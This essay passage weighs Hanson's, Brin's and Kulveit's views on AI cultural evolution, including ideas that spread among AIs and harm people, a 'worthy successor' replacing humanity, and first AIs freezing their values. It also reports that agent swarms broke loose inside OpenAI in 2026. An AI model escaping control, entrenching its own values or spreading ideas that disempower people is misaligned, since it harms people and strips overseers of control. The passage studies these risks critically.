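The science-fiction writer David Brin also puts his hopes in competition. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, Brin (2026) argues that the only conceivable way to a soft landing is to get AIs to compete with one another under well-defined incentives, because that is how modern societies partly tamed human predators. Without such incentives, he expects AIs to evolve by preying on others, as animals did. He would like people to develop AIs that protect them from predatory ones, much as dogs hold off wolves. Hanson's market also has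 rules, but he says much less about who would enforce them once AI cultures dominate the world.

Yudkowsky could add that selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not the result is worth having. He was glad that selection hadn't gone on long enough to leave reproduction as people's only aim, and Hanson's cure would restart the process with minds clever enough to pursue that aim directly. One of Hanson's commenters similarly compares selection to a river, which shapes a canyon without aiming at anything. The commenter adds that AI cultures would change the markets that are supposed to select among them, so they would have no fixed standard to adapt to.

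Hanson can answer that selection produced love, music and curiosity, and that Yudkowsky has no other example of a process that did. Yudkowsky argues that selection did so once, by a roundabout route. A single case can't show which of them is right about what selection will produce next. But Hanson is proposing to rely on selection, so he needs some reason to think it will again produce things we would recognise as good. The only reason he has offered is his claim that such things are useful.

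Competition might also stop too soon. One reader of *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* noted that an AI with its own goals would face the alignment problem too, and might refuse to build better AIs because it couldn't be sure they would share those goals. The reader used this as an argument against a foom. It is equally awkward for Hanson, because the first powerful AIs would have as much reason as we do to freeze whatever values they had.

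### Kulveit on ideas that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, who described gradual disempowerment with colleagues, also starts from cultural evolution but sees it as a threat once it runs on AIs. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, February 2026) begins in southern Africa in 1856, when a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year or so about 40,000 people had starved.

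Hardly anyone believes the prophecy now. Kulveit thinks this is because a belief that ruins the people who hold it leaves nobody to pass it on, just as a disease can't spread if it kills its victims too fast. Human cultures have produced plenty of harmful ideas, but the ones that lasted mostly harmed outsiders.

This limit depends on ideas needing human brains. A virus that lives mainly in one species can be extremely deadly to other species it infects only occasionally, because it can survive without them. Similarly, if ideas come to spread mainly among AIs, an idea could do well even if it is very bad for people. Kulveit expects ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them, which he thinks is more likely than mass suicide. In a comment, he suggests some candidates, such as the belief that AIs are our rightful successors or that people should plug themselves into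 machines that keep them blissful. Votes and property wouldn't protect anyone, because people would use them to get what the new culture had taught them to want, just as the Xhosa, he says, would have voted to kill their cattle.

His early example is much sillier. In 2024 Google's AI advised people to put glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea it had picked up from an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and other AIs then cited the article as a source for how much glue to use. More recently, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that swarms of agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. The argument depends on ideas evolving over many generations to exploit people, and neither case shows that.

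Readers found weaknesses in Kulveit's case. One pointed out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today. The same reader's more damaging objection was that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa brains to spread, yet they haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. An idea that can spread without a group of people may have no tendency to harm them. Those people could still die if the idea's new hosts compete with them for land and energy, so the objection weakens Kulveit's case but doesn't refute it.

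Tom Davidson, an AI researcher whom one commenter quotes at length, thinks people could limit AI culture as customers. They have strong instincts against dying, and he expects them to own great wealth and prefer AIs that are good for them. Someone who appears to be Kulveit replies that money doesn't protect people from ideas, since culture helps set their goals. The reply's example is the philosopher William MacAskill, who has no superhuman powers of persuasion but helped convince many people to give away income and change careers for unselfish causes. AIs that wrote for a living should be able to do at least as much. Most of the people MacAskill helped persuade would say on reflection that they are glad, so the example doesn't show that such influence is bad for people. It does show that ideas can redirect a lot of money without superhuman persuasion.

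Hanson and Kulveit both think that cultures serve their members mainly because those that didn't died out, and that this selection is failing. Kulveit worries about what will happen to humans if AI culture no longer depends on them. Hanson wants to restore the selection but doesn't insist that it act on humans, since he regards AIs as family. A culture that is adaptive for AIs carries on our lineage only if AIs are our heirs; otherwise, it is a harmful culture that spreads better through AIs than through us.

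Kulveit also predicts that losing influence will feel fine, because people will develop a culture that justifies giving the future to AIs. He doesn't name Hanson, but Hanson's views fit the description. Hanson could reply that he held these views long before any AI could write an essay in their favour, and that a belief's origin doesn't show whether it is true. By the same reasoning, tracing the fear of AI to forager instincts, as Hanson likes to do, wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken.

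### What Hanson asks of a successor

Daniel Faggella interviewed Hanson in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, part of a series about "worthy successors", minds that would deserve to steer the future after humanity. Hanson's main condition, given in the title, is that a successor be adaptive. In Faggella's summary, Hanson also warns that humanity is losing the ability to adapt, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order unless we change course radically. The summary gives no other condition, and the title's "must be" leaves open whether being adaptive is enough.

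Elsewhere Hanson hopes for more, including complexity, passion, open inquiry and the settlement of space. He also wants people to change their own values so that they care more about adapting, which he calls the hardest part of his plan in *The End of Culture*. This is surprising, because he objects to controlling the values of AIs. But he would steer people only towards survival and leave the rest open, whereas he thinks advocates of alignment want to tie AIs to one culture at one moment. Yudkowsky also rejects tying AIs to one culture in this way, so he and Hanson differ over how much to fix in advance, with Hanson wanting to fix very little.

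Competition would probably produce some of what Hanson wants without help. Settlers who spread to other stars will outnumber those who stay at home, and rivals who keep adjusting to one another should produce plenty of complexity. Open inquiry is less secure, because firms often do best by keeping discoveries secret, and AIs under heavy selection would tolerate awkward questions only where the answers helped them compete. Passion is also at risk, since a mind can work hard to pay for its electricity whether or not it enjoys anything, and markets wouldn't favor minds that do unless customers cared. If Hanson wants successors with these qualities even when they bring no competitive advantage, he has to ask somebody to protect those qualities from the selection he recommends.
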